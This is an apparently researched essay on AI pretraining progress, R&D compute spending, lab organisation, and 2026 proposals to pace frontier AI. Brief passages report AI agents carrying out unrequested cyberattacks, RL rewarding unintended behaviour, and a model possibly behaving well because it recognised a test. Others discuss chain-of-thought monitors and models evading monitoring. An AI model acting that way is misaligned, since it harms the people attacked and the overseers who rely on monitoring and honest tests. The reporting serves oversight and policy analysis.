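OpenAI's researchers treat each whole version number as a hundredfold increase in training compute. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, they aimed for a tenfold increase over GPT-4, which is half that step on a logarithmic scale. Two months later, several people who worked on the model discussed the project in a recorded conversation, which Weights & Biases summarised in *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

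The team prepared with several very large trial runs, which they called de-risking runs. At this scale, trial runs have to test the hardware and software as well as the training method. No single cluster of chips had enough compute, so OpenAI spread the training run over several clusters, which the software used for GPT-4 could not handle. Engineers changed how the system tracked the state of training. They also worked with the model's designers on its shape and settings, because the design that is best in theory may suit the hardware badly.

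The researchers measured progress mainly by loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the company knows has never been on the internet. Public exams leak into training text. Even a test of plain text prediction can mislead if its text resembles the training text, because a change that only helps the model memorise will look like an improvement in understanding. One member of the team said the internal code was still the best test text they had.

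The run was so slow at first that the status tracker showed about two years to completion, and the engineers had to speed it up while it was going. Hardware also failed often. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the run was at the limit of what the old software could handle, and that the next tenfold increase would need networks that route around faults without involving the training program.

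The most instructive fault was a bug in torch.sum, a standard routine that adds up a list of numbers. OpenAI's engineers had written their own fast routines for most of the calculations, but the program fell back on standard ones like this in a few unusual cases. The bug caused errors perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps. The engineers could easily have dismissed them as bad luck with the hardware, but they spent a long time tracing them. Ordinary loss curves offer limited help with such problems. The team said that when something on a curve looked bad, it turned out to be harmless about half the time.

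Loss fell with scale, which confirmed the team's central prediction. Members of the team also had the impression that the model had more common sense and a better grasp of nuance. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI could now use the new systems to retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people.

But the team also concluded that compute was no longer the main limit on the best model they could produce. They had begun to run short of good text, and they estimated that language models need about 100,000 times more of it than people do to learn the same things. They expected progress to come from many small gains in data efficiency, "10% here, 20% there", much as labs had earlier accumulated small gains in compute efficiency. Customers paid $75 per million input tokens for the model, 15 times the price of a version of GPT-4o. Some observers took its lukewarm reception as evidence that pretraining had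 reached a plateau.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

Testing ideas on a ladder of model sizes relies on results from smaller models being informative about larger ones. This holds best for scale-independent improvements, which save the same proportion of compute at every size, so a researcher could measure them once on a small model. But many of the most important advances have been scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the size of the run.

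The clearest example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Forethought cites experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) in which the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain was about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale of the original 2017 Transformer gives about 91. The same study projects a similar pattern for the change from Kaplan and colleagues' recipe for dividing compute to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. The two recipes are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP, but at the scale of today's largest runs the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten or more. That figure comes from a formula, since nobody has trained a frontier model with the older recipe to check it.

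Researchers can disagree about whether an improvement belongs in this class, as they do with mixture of experts, the technique behind the 512 sub-networks in Microsoft's model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats it as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought points to two other studies in which the gain rises with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP, so the size of the gain is less clear than its growth with compute.

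In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the problem with the same technique and made-up numbers. Suppose mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. On the loss curve used in the table above, the small trial would improve the loss by 0.012, from 2.553 to 2.541. A little extra tuning of the old design could easily hide a gain that small. A lab that tested the idea only at 10^20 FLOP would probably drop it and lose a fourfold saving on its largest run. With a ladder, researchers could notice the gain rising from one size to the next and keep testing the idea.

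New ideas are also at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years tuning the methods they already use. Larger experiments help to overcome this. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, because it would still give a 100-fold gain, if not a 1,000-fold one. If so, a lab with plenty of compute needs less judgement to recognise a good idea, which gives some support to Pachocki's view that better methods tend to come from such places.

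Small trials can also favour an idea that doesn't help at scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing, so a lab that trusted its small trials would throw away useful text. RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because training can only reinforce successes that occur, and small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain from RL changes with compute as cleanly as they have for pretraining.

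Davidson's own interest is in what would happen if AI systems took over a lab's research while its hardware stayed the same. In many models of this situation, the outcome depends on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is high enough, each improvement helps to produce the next one faster, and progress keeps accelerating. Otherwise progress slows down. Scale-dependent improvements could make r look higher than it is. Labs have kept increasing their training compute, so old discoveries of this kind keep becoming more valuable, and some of what looks like new algorithmic progress is the effect of more compute. That part would disappear if the amount of hardware were fixed.

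Davidson accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small. He imagines a company whose best model is trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With the 2025 methods, matching the newer model would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the apparent gain is 10/3, or about 3.3. Running the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP would remove the effect of scale. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5. These numbers are also invented, but the two answers should be close, because a company that measures its progress every few months compares runs of similar size. If the mixture-of-experts gain rises evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1.1 to 4 as compute grows 100,000-fold, a threefold increase in compute raises it by only about 13%.

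This depends on Davidson's guess about how companies do the calculation, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. His answer also addresses measurement better than discovery. On Forethought's account, each new level of compute reveals improvements that nobody could have noticed before, so a lab with fixed hardware would have to rely on those already within reach. Forethought thinks the argument could go either way, because the improvements available at some future scale may outnumber the ones found so far.

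### How much goes to experiments

Testing at many sizes is expensive, and companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. In the Epoch AI study *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of that spending that went to final training runs at three companies. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figure for the third company, OpenAI, comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

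| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on trial runs, on generating artificial training text, on basic research and on models that the companies never released. The total for each company comes from its accounts or from reporting, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs of the two Chinese companies. For each released model, they started with the training compute in FLOP and calculated

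cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, which is 9.89 × 10^14 for the Nvidia H800 chips they assumed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% during pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP then costs from $1.2 million, with high utilisation and cheap chips, to $5.6 million, with low utilisation and expensive chips. To carry this uncertainty through to the final shares, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. They also compared each company's spending with the models it released over a period starting one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model's development months before release.

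Some of these estimates are less certain than others. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out research on hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. Even so, final runs would make up most of the spending at OpenAI or Z.ai only if they cost several times as much as estimated.

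Final runs make up a larger share of a lab's FLOP than of its spending. They keep their chips busy for weeks, whereas experiments leave chips idle between jobs, after crashes and while someone looks for a bug. If OpenAI's final runs used their chips twice as efficiently as everything else did, their 9.6% of the spending would have produced 17.5% of the FLOP, which is still a minority.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments, since they can read what the leaders publish, copy what works, or train on the output of stronger models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's output, using more than 13 million exchanges. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

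Anthropic, a frontier lab, spends more on compute for R&D as a whole than on compute for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. In the first half of 2026, its compute bill was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

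In September 2026 Anthropic published figures breaking down its R&D compute by purpose. Safety work used about 6% in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a small sample, since a lab's needs change when a large run starts or ends. The share also depends on what counts as safety work. A classifier sorts the work into categories, according to a Korean summary of the disclosure, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Outside auditors would need the definitions of those categories, and could rerun the classifier on a random sample.

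Anthropic chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company wants labs to be able to coordinate a slower pace of development and describes compute as a possible "critical lever" for this. Labs could agree, for example, to reserve a share of compute for safety work or to limit the share available to AI agents that run experiments.

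### Which compute to count

The compute used to train a named model thus understates the compute used to develop it, often by a large factor. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of that size costs between $120 million and $560 million. Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on R&D compute in half a year, so even the higher figure is only about an eighth of that. The comparison is rough because Anthropic uses other chips and trains more than one model, but it suggests that the company's moderate training runs are weaker evidence than they seem that it needs little compute.

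Estimates of the returns to compute depend on whether they include the compute used for experiments. Suppose a lab trains a new model with twice as much compute as its last one, and the old methods would have needed six times as much as the last one to produce a model this good. Counting only the final training run, the lab got a factor of two from compute and a factor of three from better methods. But if it also ran five times as many experiments to find those methods, much of the factor of three may have come from compute as well.

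How much depends on what else research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling the compute for experiments while labour, including work by AI systems, stays the same would speed up progress by 37%, because extra chips are of limited use without extra ideas to test. Doubling both would double the speed. Tadepalli uses this model to attribute much of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to compute, whereas METR had credited the acceleration mainly to AI assistance.

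If a lab always uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs, final-run compute and total R&D compute grow at the same rate, and progress plotted against either has the same slope on a logarithmic scale. The slopes differ if that share changes, and there are too few published figures to tell whether it has. The choice of measure also matters when comparing companies. A competitor that learns which ideas worked can do the final run and skip most of the failed trials, so it appears to get much better returns from its compute than the lab that ran those trials.

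## How teams are arranged, how often models appear, and when labs hold back

Many groups work on the same frontier model. One group collects and filters text, another designs the pretraining run, a third builds the tasks and graders for RL, and others keep the chips running or write the tests. Their choices affect one another's work. For instance, more code in the training text may help the RL group but leave less room for general knowledge. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes go into the next run and who gets chips to test an idea.

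There is little public evidence on how labs make these decisions, and much of it comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects. He calls the leading labs' team structures a closely guarded secret, and relies on his own projects and off-the-record conversations with people who run frontier labs.

In Lambert's account, a lab can easily add people who gather data, write evaluations or build products around a model, but it can't easily add to the few who make the final choices about architecture and data, because those choices have to fit together. Lambert advises labs to keep the core modelling team small as the company grows, and to move work elsewhere only if it needs little coordination, such as shaping the model's character or preparing versions for business customers. Engineers should stay close to the researchers because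 the engineers are building tools for a model that doesn't exist yet. Long-term research needs a separate group because a modelling team thinks only about the next model or two.

Lambert's main worry about large teams is politics. The people training the models are the first to find out what works, so decisions go wrong when senior staff hold up a release until it includes something from their own group. A scaling ladder like Microsoft's partly solves this, because a change enters the baseline if it saves compute, whoever proposed it. But Microsoft chose to weight coding far more heavily than general knowledge, so people working on general knowledge have a harder time getting changes accepted.

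Leaders sometimes override the experiments by insisting on a technique that no test supports, or by approving a "yolo run", a large run that combines many changes without testing each one first. Lambert admits that these gambles can succeed because so many techniques work, but he thinks leaders set a bad precedent by ordering them.

When the Tülu 3 team allocated chips, one large run could displace many small experiments. The team used between 100 and 600 Nvidia H100s at a time. About 80% of its experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and took 8 or 32 chips for less than a day. About 19% used a model with 70 billion parameters and took 32 or 64 chips for two or three days. The team made only a handful of runs with its largest model, which had 405 billion parameters and needed 256 chips for several days. If one of these runs lasted three days, it used 768 chip-days, as much as 24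 day-long experiments on 32 chips. It also occupied more than two fifths of the chips even when the team had 600, so approving it meant asking colleagues to wait. Lambert names compute as the main bottleneck in such projects, followed by a shortage of people willing to do laborious work on the data.

This advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Lambert treats the pace of releases at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini team as evidence of a healthy culture, and then uses that culture to explain the releases. Companies that reorganised at a known date offer a slightly better test.

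### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Until 2023 Google had two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which developed large language models separately. In spring 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla study. About a week later, Google researchers outside DeepMind published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. By DeepMind's rule, PaLM's compute would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters.

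Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on 20 April 2023 that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge to form Google DeepMind. He argued that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. The new organisation released its first Gemini models that December. The merger had left some model-building teams in Google Research, and in April 2024 Pichai moved them to Google DeepMind too, so that the work needing the most compute would happen in one place.

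Later models support Google's decision to merge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, both from 2025, were among the strongest in the world when they came out, whereas Google's first chatbot, Bard, had been an embarrassment. Lambert thinks Google took longer than its rivals to find an organisation that worked. The merger's effect is hard to isolate because Google was also buying far more compute, and competitors improved over the same years without a merger.

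Meta reorganised after developers received Llama 4 badly in April 2025. It also held back Behemoth, the largest model in the family. On 30 June its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that he was combining the company's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Meta hired researchers from its main competitors at the same time. In October it cut about 600 jobs in the new unit, and Wang explained that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. His reasoning is close to Lambert's case for small core teams.

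The unit's first large language model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta reported that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If that is right, the unit became much better at training models in under a year. But many of its new members had just left OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and knew what worked there, so the gain may have come more from them than from the new structure.

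DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that anyone with an idea could use the company's training cluster without asking permission, and that the company then gave promising ideas more people and hardware. His example was multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes an answer. One young researcher became interested in the problem, and a team spent months making the technique work. DeepSeek built it into V2 and V3, both released in 2024. This freedom suits a small company better than one where hundreds of researchers compete for the same chips.

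### How often models appear

Labs release new models more often than they train new base models, since they can keep improving an existing base with more RL and better data for the later training stages. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, also had the same pretraining loss as each other. Equal loss suggests that pretraining contributed little to the difference between two models, though it doesn't prove that they share a base.

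Version numbers are a poor guide to what has changed. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement in pretraining resumed with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

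Anthropic released models about every two months in 2026. Mythos Preview came first, in April, and Fable 5 followed in June with the same pretraining loss. Fable 5.1, released in August, improved the loss only slightly, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 made larger gains in the autumn. The table gives the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column covers models that Anthropic had trained but not released.

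| Month in 2026 | Released model on offer | AECI | AECI of unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | 169.9 | |
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 (the strongest released so far) | 179.4 | 186.3 |

The lead of Anthropic's unreleased models grew from about one point to seven in three months, so over this short period its releases gave outsiders an increasingly outdated picture of what the company could do. Anthropic was already using the strongest of these models for its own work. In November, OpenAI also had an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

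A lab may delay a release to finish safety tests or add more RL, but it also needs hardware that can serve the model to customers. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* explains how memory limits the size of a widely used model. A server with eight of Nvidia's older chips has 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, while a newer NVL72 system, which links 72 chips, has 14 to 20 terabytes. Stored at one byte per parameter, Microsoft's 962-billion-parameter model takes up almost a terabyte. It would fill most of the memory in the largest older server before handling any requests, but 7% or less of the memory in an NVL72.

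Nesov therefore expected OpenAI to keep the fairly small GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough of the new systems, around the middle or end of 2026. Any larger model released sooner would have to be expensive or have tight usage limits. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, which fits the forecast, but the timing alone doesn't establish that memory was the reason.

### Trends that companies plan to meet

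Steady progress can continue partly because companies expect it and prepare for it. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many firms, and a supplier that is ready too early has nobody to sell to. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what each generation would require and when. Each supplier could then invest on the assumption that the others were working towards the same date, and this investment helped the forecast come true.

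Planning did not remove physical limits. Manufacturers had also expected clock speeds to keep rising, but speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Intel acknowledged in 2015 that each new generation of chips was taking closer to two and a half years than two, and the industry published its last old-style international roadmap in 2016.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling looked steady when plotted against time, but the return on each researcher was falling steeply.

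AI companies plan their inputs in a similar way. Labs order data centres years ahead, chip designers plan products around the expected orders, and investors lend against the expected growth. Suleyman's thousandfold forecast partly describes what Microsoft and its competitors intend to build. The companies' results look less planned, because a company following an established trend would be unlikely to produce the sharp acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

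Anyone who extends a trend in AI capability is therefore also forecasting spending. On the corrected loss curve, a lab that multiplies its training compute by ten every two years removes about a third of the remaining excess loss in that time. If money or electricity runs short and the tenfold increase takes four years, the same reduction also takes four years, so progress is half as fast even though the returns to compute are unchanged. A company can cause the same slowdown deliberately by training its next model later.

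### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in September 2026. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that with present models, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

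Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. By December, OpenAI had made the same commitment on evaluators, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but no chief executives, according to DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*.

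Evaluators may see evidence that the public never does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a review with unusually high access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

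On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files of parameters that a thief could copy. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement in full, and a commenter on the post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

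Unlike most of the proposals, the delay is a real decision that sets Anthropic back, but it is narrower than the title of that post suggests. Anthropic postponed one pretraining run and can still run experiments and do RL on existing base models. It may also recover some of the lost time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, six weeks of progress would save about 12% of the compute, so the delayed run would produce a better model than the same run in November.

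In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general pause, arguing that it would leave the field to authoritarian states and forgo great benefits. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's role in improving itself. He also argues that a company can change its competitors' behaviour by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

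Critics doubt this goes far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he wants companies to pause AI research and development while governments negotiate an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead by example also pushes its competitors to build stronger models faster. Six weeks is very little by Lifland's standard, and its value depends mainly on what Anthropic fixes in that time and whether other labs follow.

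### A common limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a shared limit a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for pretraining loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in safety standards. He proposes that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written chain of thought.

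Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, although he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months, so an agreement would have to come quickly to make a difference.

Nobody has committed to such a limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea and hoped the field could agree on common limits. He linked it to a White House accord in which labs promised to establish safety standards. But three OpenAI staff members responded to criticism by saying they were not making a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

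The criticism concerned how models divide text into tokens. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 65, their losses per token are 2.00 and 1.54, so a fixed limit would stop the second model first. Labs could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text, and OpenAI's staff replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

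Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections that are harder to fix. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

A lab could also easily make its pretraining loss look worse. It could lower the learning rate differently near the end of pretraining, or train partly towards a different objective, and still get an equally good model after RL. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for a low loss. To look weak on a measure of finished work such as the ECI, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could catch the lie. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its results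 on the test text.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier RL on smaller base models. He considers this more dangerous because RL rewards whatever scores well, including behaviour its designers did not want. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with graders) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

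Kaplan supports this with four models that went through the same later training. An automated audit gave them the following scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The pattern is suggestive, but Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well for that reason. The comparison also changes the base model while keeping the later training the same, so it doesn't test what happens when a lab gives a small base model much more RL, which is what Kaplan fears.

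Pachocki also has good arguments. A lab can use a single number that does not saturate as an early warning of abilities that no test covers, and can measure it before RL begins. Stronger base models may also be harder to supervise. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects monitoring models to improve as well. That answer is incomplete, because a better monitor still cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down.

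Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports Amodei's proposed waiting period, in which a lab would evaluate a newly trained frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI. Together, these measures and the waiting period cover more of the cycle than a limit on loss, but they are more complicated to agree on and, like that limit, remain proposals.

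A limit on any property of finished models also leaves labs free to improve their methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, makes a similar point and prefers caps on compute. A lab that holds back its training runs but keeps improving its methods can jump ahead as soon as the limit ends. A cap on all R&D compute would slow experiments and RL as well as pretraining.

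Existing laws set compute thresholds for individual models. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP count as frontier models and are subject to extra safety duties. Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft's run, at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, would still fall below it.

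## Pretraining: is prediction error still falling?

By late 2024 many people in the industry thought pretraining was nearing its limits. That November, The Information and Bloomberg reported that the newest large models at OpenAI and its main competitors were improving less than the companies had hoped. In December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that chips and data centres keep improving but the supply of text is limited, because there is only one internet, whose contents he compared to a fossil fuel.

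The models of 2025 seemed to confirm this. Many users found GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, disappointing for its price. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI news site Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, breaking the pattern of hundredfold increases between whole-number releases. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

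### Why so few labs tried a much larger run

A plateau would mean that a much larger run brings little improvement. Hardly anyone had attempted such a run, so the absence of larger models was poor evidence of a plateau. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the old pattern of compute growth, and OpenAI could not easily spare the hardware.

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip at the time, can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it completes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 325,000 chips for three months. Josh You estimates that it would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. He thinks OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, so a single run would have used around half of them, which he calls "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed those chips to run experiments and serve customers, and Transformer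 cites an estimate that answering requests took 44% of its compute.

Most labs would also have had to spread the run over several sites, which is less efficient. xAI's Colossus in Memphis was probably the only data centre large enough to hold the whole run. Some observers thought xAI had done a run of 10^27 FLOP, but other estimates were closer to 10^26.

For a time, labs could also get similar gains from RL on an existing base model, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Researchers at Epoch AI thought spending on the later training stages could keep growing at the same pace for little more than a year, after which very large pretraining runs might look attractive again. Josh You did not expect a run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

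These two accounts of 2025 lead to different predictions. If pretraining had stopped working, loss would stay flat as the new data centres opened, but if labs had merely lacked hardware, or had better uses for it, loss would start to fall again. Outsiders could not check which happened because the leading labs kept their loss figures secret.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its figures, measured on its own held-out code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the rounded values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 机器之心 gives the other values below.

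| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | Typical probability for the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column converts the loss back to a probability, e^(−loss), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

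Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in little space, because it need only record where the text departs from the predictions. The space needed, in bits per token, is the loss divided by ln 2. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and 132 kilobytes with the unreleased model. Pachocki adds that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce the loss, so a lab cannot improve this figure by having the model reason for longer.

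The claim that pretraining had stopped improving was wrong, though the doubters were partly right about 2023 to 2025, when the loss of OpenAI's main models hardly moved. GPT-4.5, which used much more compute, had a lower loss than the models released around the same time, and the complaints about it concerned its usefulness and price. OpenAI's curve was flat largely because the company then went back to base models that were no better than GPT-4 at predicting this text. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.115, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

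Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan published the loss of its models since Claude 1. The losses again come from 机器之心's reporting, and Fable 5.2 is dated to Anthropic's announcement on 9 November.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
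| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

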